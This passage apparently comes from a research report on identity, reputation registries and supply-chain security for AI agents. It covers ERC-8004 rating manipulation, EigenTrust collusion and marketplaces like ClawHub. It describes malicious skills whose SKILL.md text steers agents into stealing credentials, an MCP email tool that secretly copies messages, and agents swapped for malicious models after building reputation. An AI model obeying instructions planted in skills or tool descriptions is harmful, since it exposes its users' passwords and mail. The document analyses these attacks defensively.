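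Another forum has a different name and receives a different result, so the two forums can't match their records. A forum could also let her register several agents. With a limit of three per person, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have registered at most 51,000 agents.

This gets around Douceur's result by accepting the authority he said was necessary, one that decides who counts as a separate participant. It addresses only one of Moltbook's three failures. A thief with a stolen API key could still have posted as somebody else's agent unless each post also needed a signature. A credential also doesn't show that an AI wrote a post, because it proves only that a person is behind the account. That person may be a fraudster, though a forum that bans her can keep her from coming back under a new name.

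The best-known scheme of this kind is World ID, from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a code, which World compares with earlier codes to see whether the person has already enrolled. In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a World ID holder link agents to her credential. A website can then confirm that a unique person is behind an agent and set limits per person, however many agents she runs.

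Critics object to biometrics because nobody can replace an iris the way an operator replaces a leaked key. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and in 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete what it had collected in Kenya. World replies that it splits each code among several organisations, so that none holds a complete one, and that the Orb does not keep the photographs. This reduces the damage from a leak, but people still have to trust the Orb and the organisations. An issuer that relied on government documents could avoid iris scans.

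Requiring identity documents also excludes people, since many have no passport, just as many live far from an Orb. Adler and colleagues want several issuers that use different methods, so that more people can qualify. This loosens the limit on credentials per person, because someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five. A forum could also admit people without a credential and allow them fewer posts, which seems fairer than shutting them out.

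Renting is harder to prevent. If people lend their credentials for $20 each, an attacker who wants 50 votes pays $1,000, as in the last row of the table. Issuers can require periodic face scans, but the attacker can pay lenders to complete those too. Bans deter lenders more, because a banned lender also loses her own access to the forum. The attacker can also rent only as many credentials as there are people willing to lend them. Personhood credentials therefore defend well against a script that creates a million accounts, but poorly against a small, well-funded campaign.

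### Meta's purchase

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Zerhoudi and colleagues had found posts from only 120,811 agents.

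Meta was interested in Moltbook's approach to identity. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who said Moltbook "establishes a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Evidence from the forum suggests that this overstates the verification. Agents were linked to their owners by an email address and a post on X, often from an account with no followers, and for a time anybody could take over an agent. Meta could build a stronger registry by linking agents to people it already knows from its other services, but it would then learn a great deal about what those people's agents do. Meta let Moltbook's existing customers keep using the forum only temporarily.

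## Registries and reputation scores for unknown agents

In the Denver example, the booking agent had to find another company's agent and decide to use it before handing over the fare search. A signature would help the booking agent recognise a search agent it had used before, and a narrow grant would limit the damage a bad one could do. Neither would help it choose between two search agents it had never dealt with.

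People dealing with a stranger can look in a directory and read reviews. The equivalent for agents is a registry, which lists agents or tools and records statements about them. Some registries also collect ratings from earlier clients, which readers can use to calculate a reputation score. Registries differ most in who decides which agents are listed. ERC-8004, which has produced a large public record to study, lets anyone register.

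### How ERC-8004 works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed using it as a directory in which agents could find and judge unfamiliar agents from other organisations. The identity and reputation parts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September they were running on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells services to blockchain developers.

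Suppose the search agent's operator wants new clients to find it:

1. The operator pays a small network fee, and the Identity Registry creates a numbered entry that the operator owns.
2. The entry points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services.
3. The booking agent looks through the entries, reads the file and asks the Reputation Registry what earlier clients reported.
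4. After the job, the booking agent can submit feedback, which consists of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and a link to a longer file. That file can include proof of payment.
5. For a job where mistakes are expensive, the search agent can ask a named validator to check its work through the Validation Registry. The request contains a hash of the work, and the validator answers with a score from 0 to 100.

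A validator could repeat the job and forfeit a deposit if it reports falsely. It could also rely on special hardware that proves which code ran, or on a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced the output. So far these are plans. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the Validation Registry as not yet meaningfully populated, and Singh reports that its developers have since withdrawn it for rework. The booking agent therefore has only the reviews, without the checks intended for high-stakes work.

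The Reputation Registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard stores ratings without turning them into an official score. A reader chooses which reviewers to count and gets the average of their ratings. An earlier version of the standard let clients rate an agent only with that agent's signed permission, and it limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither rule and only stop an agent's owner and operators from rating it. As a result, an agent can no longer block ratings from dissatisfied clients, but strangers who never hired it can also rate it.

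Ethereum acknowledged that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation even with the permission rule. It expected other companies to build scoring systems that identify trustworthy reviewers, and saw its own contribution as making the ratings public in a common format.

### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

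| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

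Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries advertised a service that a client could try to use. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no registration file. A few accounts held most of the entries on Ethereum and Base, but this doesn't necessarily indicate abuse, because some platforms register agents for their customers. One account on Base received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

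Even honest ratings are hard to use, because clients put star ratings, response times and revenue in the same field. An agent with ratings of 80 and 90 and one revenue report of $1,600 would have an average score of 590. Filtering by label only partly solves this, because reviewers who used the label "review" on Ethereum mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

Many entries also contain little information about any job. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 that one Ethereum agent received the day after launch. The comment, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry," has no mention of a task or payment.

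Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers with a common source. A common source doesn't prove that one person controls a group, since a company that funds its customers' accounts would leave the same trace. But in the largest groups, reviewers also moved through long lists of agents using the same scores and labels, which looks much more like a script than like customers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

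Across the three networks, removing the flagged ratings leaves 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents with no ratings. Even if the method wrongly flagged many reviewers, a booking agent would have little evidence for judging most of the agents it found.

### What it costs to move an average

The contracts accept numbers of up to 38 digits, so one rating can move a plain average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can change the average to *τ* with a single rating of

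(*n* + 1) × *τ* − *n* × *m*.

An agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 drops to zero after one rating of −9,500. A reader can prevent this by ignoring numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several top ratings, and the number required to reach *τ* is

*n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 needs 20 more perfect scores to raise its average to 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that the typical agent needs only one more perfect score to pass 90. Submitting that score cost $0.055 in network fees on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

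So far there is little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments could be traced, the average agent had received $16.74 in total and the typical one $0.70. Even $0.70 is 259 times the cost of the attack, but the figures are for an experiment with cheap fakes and few customers. Nobody has yet shown that a faked score led to a loss.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real job for each rating. The obvious evidence is proof of payment, which an attacker can produce by hiring his own agent. He pays it $100 from one account, receives the $100 in another and loses only the fees. Showing that the money moved between different people requires something like the funding traces. Xiong and colleagues also suggest a deposit that a reviewer loses if a rating turns out to be false. This would cost the attacker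 real money, but somebody would have to settle disputes.

### EigenTrust and the fake pair

Counting every rating equally is what makes fake reviewers so effective. EigenTrust, a method from peer-to-peer networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, adapt it for AI agents. The basic equation is

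*t* = (1 − *a*) · *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* · *p*.

Here *t* lists each agent's trust, and the entries add up to 1. The table *C* contains the ratings, scaled so that the ratings each agent gives also add up to 1. The list *p* identifies the agents the system trusts from the start, and *a* is the weight given to *p*. An agent's trust comes partly from *p* and partly from the agents that rate it, in proportion to their own trust. A computer starts with any guess for *t* and applies the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by 1 − *a*, so the answer settles quickly.

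Now suppose an attacker creates two fake agents, X and Y, that rate only each other. Without a rating from outside, their trust is zero, because *p* gives them nothing and there is nothing to pass back and forth. The attacker then does one job well, and an honest agent with trust *c* gives X a share *w* of its ratings. Call the pair's joint trust *T*. Everything the pair holds flows back to the pair, so

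*T* = (1 − *a*) × (*T* + *w* × *c*),

which gives

*T* = ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × *w* × *c*.

When *a* is 0.1, the pair ends up with nine times *w* × *c*. An honest newcomer with the same single rating gets 0.9 times *w* × *c*, a tenth as much, because it passes its trust on to others while the pair rate only each other.

A thousand fake agents that rate only each other would share the same total score as two. This improves on a plain average, where every additional fake reviewer counts. The attacker has to collect ratings from honest agents, and each rating takes some work or deception.

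Raising *a* weakens the fake pair but also makes it harder for newcomers to earn trust. A small example network has one pre-trusted agent, P, which gives all its ratings to an honest agent, H. H gives 80% of its ratings to P and 20% to a stranger. The stranger is either X, with its partner Y, or an honest newcomer that rates only P.

| *a* | Pair's trust as a multiple of *w* × *c* | Pair's share of all trust | Honest newcomer's share in the same position |
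|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 46.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 26.2% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.3% | 3.2% |

When *a* is 0.1, an agent that gives the fakes a fifth of its ratings hands them almost half of all the trust in the network. At 0.5 they get about 6%, but the newcomer's share falls by more than half. Newcomers further from P lose more. Trust that passes through three ratings shrinks to at most 73% of its starting value at 0.1 and 12.5% at 0.5. If *a* were 1, ratings would not count and the score would be a list of agents that somebody had approved.

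The choice of pre-trusted agents matters at least as much as *a*. Zhang, Ma and colleagues simulated an ordinary attack by a group of colluding agents. The attackers succeeded 3.9% of the time when EigenTrust started from known honest agents, and 14.1% when clients chose agents at random, with no reputation system. When the system gave every agent the same starting trust, including the fakes, the attackers succeeded 23.0% of the time, more often than with no reputation system.

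Even a good starting point failed when attackers switched to a different kind of work. In a second simulation, with 100 agents, attackers earned good ratings for writing code and then gave bad service in security reviews. They succeeded 37.6% of the time against ordinary EigenTrust. Using a separate score for each kind of work lowered this to 21.6%, about the same as choosing agents at random. The version of EigenTrust that Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose lowered it to 2.9%, mainly because it destroys or freezes an agent's deposit when there is proof of fraud. Without that penalty, attackers succeeded 33.3% of the time.

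The simulation assumes that proof is available, which is generous because a search agent that omits a cheaper fare may leave no evidence, unlike one that lists a nonexistent seat. The system also had a false-positive rate of 54.9%, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues say it would need better thresholds, an appeals process and human oversight before real use.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits the total credit that honest agents extend to any group, and creating more identities inside the group doesn't raise the limit. As with EigenTrust, an attacker has to win over honest agents rather than just create accounts.

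### When a good record describes a different agent

Past ratings can be a less reliable guide to an agent than to a person, because an agent's operator can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool overnight without changing the ratings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which an operator registers an agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

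ERC-8004 gives attackers an even simpler route, because the owner of an entry can sell it like any other blockchain collectible. Singh warns that an attacker can buy an old identity with a clean history. The buyer also gets its ratings. A client can check the ledger for a change of owner, but a sale of the whole company that runs the agent wouldn't appear there.

Even an unchanged agent may not repeat its past performance. In the proposal's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, a blockchain developer objected that an agent's outputs vary from one run to the next, so a good rating for one result doesn't guarantee another. Ratings are still useful despite this variation, as restaurant reviews are, but a few aren't enough. Frequent updates make it harder to collect enough ratings for any one version. An agent that receives ten ratings a week and changes every week may display 200 ratings,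 but only the last ten describe the current version.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues try to tie the record to what earned it with an identifier called BAID, for Binding Agent ID. In simplified form, it is

BAID = hash(program, hash(configuration), owner's ID, random number).

The configuration can include hashes of the model's weights and instructions, along with its tool permissions and safety rules. Changing any of these changes the identifier. The random number prevents guessing, like the random text in AP2's mandates.

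If an agent's identifier changed completely with every update, each new version would have no history, so the design links the versions. For each update, the system hashes the old version's value together with a summary of the change and the operator's signature. A client can then see that version 7 followed version 6 and decide how much of version 6's record to count.

The hash alone doesn't show that the registered version is the one running. Under the proposal, the agent proves this when it starts, periodically produces further evidence from its logs, and gives a stronger proof of an exchange if it is disputed. In tests with three kinds of agent, producing a proof took about 45 to 52 seconds for one kilobyte of data and 180 to 190 seconds for 16 kilobytes. Checking one took less than a tenth of a second. A client can therefore check proofs routinely, but the operator can't produce one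 for every step, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues say that proving all of a language model's reasoning takes too much computation for everyday use.

Rented models are a bigger obstacle, because many operators use a model that runs on another company's servers and can't hash its weights. They can record the model's name, but then clients depend on the provider to say when the model changes. The hash also changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions or adds "prefer sellers that pay us", so somebody still has to read the change to know which one happened. Prompt injection may leave the hash unchanged, because the attacker's text arrives as ordinary input.

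Ramil and colleagues also propose comparing an agent's behavior with how its declared model should behave. This could expose a crude swap of one model for another without relying on a certificate. I expect it to work less well against a model that misbehaves only on the few valuable jobs an attacker cares about.

Another option is to require a deposit, so that cheating costs an agent money whatever its record. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' design, the amount an agent can lose from its deposit must at least equal the most it could gain from one attack. If the fake seat earns $390 and the agent can lose half its deposit, the deposit must be at least $780. But an agent serving 1,000 travellers at once could steal $390,000 before anyone complained, and a deposit large enough to cover this would keep out almost every small operator.

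### Registries that check who comes in

A registry can check applicants instead of sorting out fakes afterwards. The Agent Name Service does this using the internet's existing domain name system, which turns names such as hotel.example into network addresses. According to Ramil and colleagues, the wider framework records a hash of the agent's model but relies on outside issuers to vouch for the model. A client learns what the issuer said about the agent, so an attacker who compromises the issuer can get a swapped model approved.

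*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design in more detail. Several of the researchers work at CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain. At the top of the design, a root approves registries, which list agents. If the owner of abc.com wants to list an agent, a registry checks that she controls the domain and gives the agent a longer name, such as abc.com.atiagent.cn. A search service called a resolver copies the listings from approved registries and answers queries such as "find an agent that compares air fares".

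The longer name shows a client which registry checked the agent. If criminals take over a registry, the root can revoke it and warn the resolvers, which then leave that registry's agents out of search results. Honest operators who used the registry can also disappear from the results, though they did nothing wrong. They keep their original domain names, but clients who search only through the resolvers won't find them.

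OpenAgenet goes further in controlling admission. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, divides the work among several bodies:

- A committee decides which registrars and search services may take part, and records its decisions on a blockchain.
- Registrars check an applicant's documents but can't admit it.
- The root service verifies each application, accepts or rejects it, and signs a record of the accepted version.
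- Search services return accepted agents, and only in the fields they have permission to cover. One approved for manufacturing shouldn't list medical agents.

Registrars and search services need both an active status from the committee and a credential from the root, so the committee can stop one before its credential expires. The root also has some power over which agents are found, because it maintains the list of subject labels that registrars attach to agents and search services use to find them. An agent whose work doesn't fit any label may be hard to find even though the root has accepted it.

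| | ERC-8004 | Domain-name design | OpenAgenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits an agent | Nobody; anyone can register | A registry that the root has approved | The root, after a registrar's checks |
| Who can remove it | Nobody can erase its history | The owner can unregister it; the root can revoke its whole registry | The root decides which versions count as accepted |
| What a listing proves | Who controls the entry, and which file belongs to it | Who controls the original name, and which registry checked it | That the root accepted this version under its rules |

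None of these listings proves that the agent compares fares well or that it is harmless. Listings also go out of date. In another simulation by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, with 200 agents, a central directory found a working partner every time when all agents stayed online. At the higher of two levels of random disconnection, its success rate fell to 87.5% because it kept recommending agents that had gone offline. Sending the request to the agents themselves still worked every time but used more traffic.

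Both controlled designs have run only as prototypes or pilots. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that a search takes 25 milliseconds on average, which shows that checking admission needn't make searches slow. This result doesn't show whether registries would check applicants carefully once they had thousands of paying customers.

### Who should hold the root of trust?

Each of these systems depends on someone's judgement about whom to trust first. In EigenTrust, this judgement is written as *p*. The domain-name design and OpenAgenet leave it to a root. ERC-8004 has no official root, but a client that wants a useful average must choose which reviewers to count. Most clients will probably get that list from a scoring company, which then does much of what a root does without having been appointed.

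One argument for a public root, run by a government or an international body, is that it would let the booking agent and the search agent check each other without a prior agreement, even if they belong to different registries in different countries. Everyone would also know whose warning to follow when a key leaks. A public body can be required to publish its rules and hear appeals, and it may have access to company registers and identity documents that a private firm has to buy or copy.

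The objection is that the same body can exclude people. A government could remove a newspaper's agent, or a foreign company's during a trade dispute, and call it a security measure. The example name abc.com.atiagent.cn sits under China's national domain, so a foreign operator that took such a name would depend on authorities both at home and in China. A US registry would put Chinese operators in the same position. This makes a single global root unlikely, whatever its technical advantages. Xu, who works at a Chinese state research institute, instead proposes a separate root for each group of organisations, and the groups could later recognise one another's roots.

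Competition between roots protects operators from wrongful exclusion, but it gives fraudsters more places to apply. Suppose each registry admits a given fraudster 2% of the time and a shop accepts agents from any of 20 registries. If their decisions are independent, a fraudster who applies to all of them gets in somewhere with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

Suppose each registry also wrongly rejects an honest operator 2% of the time. A rejected operator is shut out if there is only one registry, but with 20 it will almost certainly find one that accepts it. Real registries won't be equally careful, and the TRUSTe seals showed that a lax certifier attracts untrustworthy sites. The shop can refuse to recognise the worst registries, but a small hotel can't judge 20 of them and will leave the decision to its software supplier or web network.

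Official standards work doesn't yet settle the matter. NIST's preference for existing standards could work with several roots. The ITU distinguishes identity from trustworthiness, which suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Public bodies already keep registers of companies, so they are well placed to confirm that a key belongs to a registered company. They are much less suited to judging whether that company's agent finds good fares. Several competing reviewers could do that, with clients free to switch between them and ratings open for anyone to check.

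This division would still leave out a programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop and has no registered company. She could use a domain name, as in signed web requests, or a personhood credential that limits her to a few accounts without revealing her name. If registries required proof of company registration, she would have to work through a large platform, which would become her root of trust.

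Transparency would make any root more acceptable. Zhang, Yao and colleagues include a public log of registrations and certificates in their stronger levels of checking, so that nobody can quietly change an agent's identity. A public log of removals, with reasons, would likewise prevent the root from quietly removing an agent. If a government removed a newspaper's agent, the log would give other registries the evidence they need to keep listing it, though it couldn't force the government to reinstate the agent.

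## Malicious skills and tool servers

Even after a registry has vetted an agent and recorded a hash of its configuration, the agent's user can change its behaviour by installing an add-on. The two main kinds of add-on are skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions in ordinary language, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as sending an email. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data.

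Anyone who installs an add-on relies on its author, on the authors of any code it uses, and on everyone who can later change the add-on or that code. Engineers call this a software supply chain.

### How text in an add-on steers an agent

A language model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and the tool descriptions together as text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences carry the user's authority. A weather skill might include an instruction to read the file containing the user's passwords in order to "set up the connection". *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection that includes 703 malicious skills, describes this way of disguising credential theft as authentication setup. One skill in the collection ran an attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

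In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills. Of these vulnerabilities, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in executable code, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them.

An agent decides when and how to use a tool by reading the description that the tool server sends. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, warn that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and that an attacker can change a description in a later update. Otsuka and colleagues point out that MCP does little to show who runs a server, because its designers left identity out of its scope.

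Skills run with the agent's access to files, passwords and the network. According to Unit 42, a security research group, a malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the public skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents ran on. At the start of February 2026, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it and judged 341 malicious. Koi attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Its account is written in the voice of a researcher's OpenClaw agent, which had asked who was vetting the skills it kept installing. The researcher then checked every finding.

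The skills had names such as youtube-summarize-pro and came with professional-looking instructions. The attack worked as follows:

1. The instructions listed a "prerequisite", a helper program that the user had to install first.
2. On Windows, a link led to a ZIP file locked with a password, so that antivirus scanners couldn't look inside. On a Mac, it led to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal.
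3. The Mac command displayed a harmless-looking installer address and hid the real one in encoded text. It downloaded a script, which downloaded the malware.
4. The Mac malware collected passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and private keys. The Windows version also recorded keystrokes.

The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. One searched a betting market as advertised, but code around line 180 also gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

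Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January, so the first wave was online for less than a week before the audit. The campaign continued, and by 16 February Koi counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* reports that ClawHub's operators hid some of the malicious skills from search but missed others. OpenClaw also added a way for users to report skills, according to The Hacker News (2026). Koi doesn't report how many people installed the malware.

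A careful user could have noticed that the "prerequisite" came from an unrelated GitHub account or a text-sharing site. Many of the skills had names ending in random characters, such as auto-updater-161ks, and 29 imitated the name of ClawHub itself. The Mac program had no Apple developer certificate. Download counts and ratings were unreliable because the attackers had inflated them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

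### The email tool that copied every message

The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. An independent developer copied the code of Postmark's own version from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi found nothing wrong with the first 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. The assistant could not notice the copying, because the tool still reported that each email had gone out.

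Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour between versions. The firm published its report on 25 September, eight days after the harmful release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept leaking users' emails until the users removed them.

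Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation. Koi calls this a guess, and one company can easily download the same package many times.

The developer of postmark-mcp may have been an impostor who waited two days before publishing the harmful version, although Koi also portrays the package as a tool that teams had come to rely on before it became malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says the developer first published it on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later. The download figures fit this shorter history. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which a package with 1,500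 a week would reach in about eight days.

Users could have checked whether Postmark's own site or repository pointed to the npm package. They could also have compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16, or searched their mail logs for a recipient they didn't recognise.

### Software provenance step by step

Suppose an honest developer publishes version 2.0 of a mail tool. Five steps let a stranger check where it came from:

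1. **Hash.** She computes a hash of the package file.
2. **Sign.** She signs the hash with her private key.
3. **Log.** She enters the hash and signature in a public log that accepts new entries but never removes old ones.
4. **Pin.** A user's project records version 2.0 and its hash. The installer then rejects any other file, including a newer version, until somebody changes the record.
5. **Attest.** The service that builds the package from her source code signs a statement naming the repository, the exact revision and the hash of the result. Users can then check that the package came from the code that reviewers read.

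The log needs protection against its own operator, who might want to alter an old entry. A common design combines the entries' hashes in pairs. With four entries, A to D, it looks like this:

```
AB   = hash(A, B)
CD   = hash(C, D)
root = hash(AB, CD)
```

To check that C is in the log, a user needs only D and AB. She computes CD, then the root, and compares it with the root the operator published. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the check, so a log with a million entries needs about 20. Altering any entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can catch the operator. Users must also compare roots with each other, or the operator could show them different logs.

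A public log is most useful after somebody steals a developer's signing key. The thief can put a valid signature on a fake version 2.1, but users who insist on a log entry won't install it unless the thief logs it, and then the developer can see a release that she never made.

### What these steps would have changed

| Step | ClawHavoc | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Covers the skill's text but not the malware behind its links | Matches, because the developer published the harmful file himself |
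| Signature | Shows which account uploaded the skill | Shows that the publisher was the developer and not Postmark |
| Public log | Connects skills signed with the same key | Could alert Postmark to a stranger's package under its name |
| Pinned version | No help on first installation | Keeps existing users on a clean version until they update |
| Build attestation | Doesn't cover the separate download | Names the source repository, which users could compare with Postmark's |

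None of the steps would have stopped a user who trusted the developer from installing version 1.0.16. According to Koi, the developer was a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. If Postmark itself had added the line, the package would have passed even the comparison with Postmark's key. A build attestation would at least have forced a dishonest publisher either to put the line in public source code, where somebody might read it, or to name a source that doesn't match the package.

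Provenance helps much more when a stranger takes over an honest author's address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, fetch skills from GitHub without keeping copies. If an author renames her GitHub account, a stranger can sometimes register the old name, recreate the repository and supply his own files. The researchers found 121 skills exposed this way through seven repositories, including one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the old names so nobody could exploit them. The stranger's files would fail a check against a pinned hash, and he couldn't sign them with the author's key.

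Pinning is rare, however. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills. Of the 2,871 that relied on other software, only 41 pinned every version. Leaving a version open also brings in security fixes automatically, so a user who pins everything has to keep reviewing updates.

Tool servers that run on their operator's computers are harder to check, because the user receives no package to hash. The operator can rewrite the code at any time. The agent's software could store a hash of the tool descriptions and warn the user when they change, but the operator could add a hidden blind copy to outgoing emails without changing the description.

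### Why the counts of harmful skills disagree

| Study | Skills examined in 2026 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February | Audit of every skill, with findings checked by a researcher | 11.9% malicious |
| Koi, update | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, 16 February | Continued scanning | About 7.7% malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other sites, January | Ran suspicious skills, then reviewed them by hand | 0.16% malicious |
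| Holzbauer and colleagues | 14,244 on ClawHub, March | Collected the verdicts of ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% flagged |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | Automated verdicts based on several scanners | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp, July and August | An AI model read the files; nearly all were also run | 5.4% malicious or suspicious |

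The highest figures are mostly counts of skills that could do damage, whatever their authors intended. A skill that reads a password to log in to a calendar can look much like one that steals the password. Even among the skills that Pandey and colleagues' system linked to a threat, about a third were hacking tools that their authors had published as such.

Counts of malicious skills also depend on when and where the skills were collected. Koi looked at ClawHub during an attack, while Liu and colleagues had collected skills from different sites in January. Copies also inflate the counts. The security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in its *Technical Report* (2026), counting a skill again whenever somebody republished it under another name. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

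Estimates of the percentage of ClawHub skills that are malicious are especially unreliable because the marketplace grew so quickly. Antiy CERT counted at least 1,184 malicious skills, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces to twelve accounts, one of them responsible for 677. *SkillGate* (2026) puts those 1,184 at roughly 20% of the marketplace, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same percentage for "over 800" skills. The two counts can't both be a fifth of the same total, and Koi's 824 were well under a tenth of the skills on ClawHub when Koi reported them. Antiy reported 3,498 skills on the site after many removals, so dividing a count that includes deleted skills by that total would overstate the percentage.

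### False alarms and missed attacks

Malicious skills are rare enough outside campaigns that a scanner with a low error rate still produces mostly false alarms. If *r* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then the share of its warnings that are correct is

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

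If *r*, the share of skills that are malicious, is 0.16%, a scanner that catches every malicious skill but also flags 5% of harmless ones will be right in about 3% of its warnings. For half of its warnings to be right, it could flag only about one harmless skill in 625. Liu and colleagues' results show the same problem in practice. Their first scan flagged 4,287 skills, 762 of those did something suspicious when run, and manual review confirmed 157.

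Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by comparing flagged skills with the software projects they belonged to. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure probably understates the risk. The sample left out ClawHub, where the best-documented campaign took place, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare them with. To save money, the analysis read at most 100 lines from each of three project files, so it could have missed a backdoor outside those lines. An attacker can also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

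Scanners also miss a great deal. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two security specialists judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The site's three scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the specialists thought needed attention, a broader group than malicious skills. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

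Part of the reason is that the scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found that all three flagged the same skill only 0.69% of the time. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's system judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive access, flagged 14 of those 206, but three-quarters of the skills judged merely suspicious. ClawHub's final verdicts came from an AI model that had seen the scanners' results, so they aren't an independent test of any of the scanners.

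### Review, sandboxes and narrow permissions

Reading the changes between two versions would have exposed postmark-mcp, because only one line had changed. Reviewing everything is unrealistic, but Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of downloads. Reviewing those roughly 6,500 skills would therefore have covered nearly half of downloads in June 2026. Volunteers are unlikely to do these reviews, since 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

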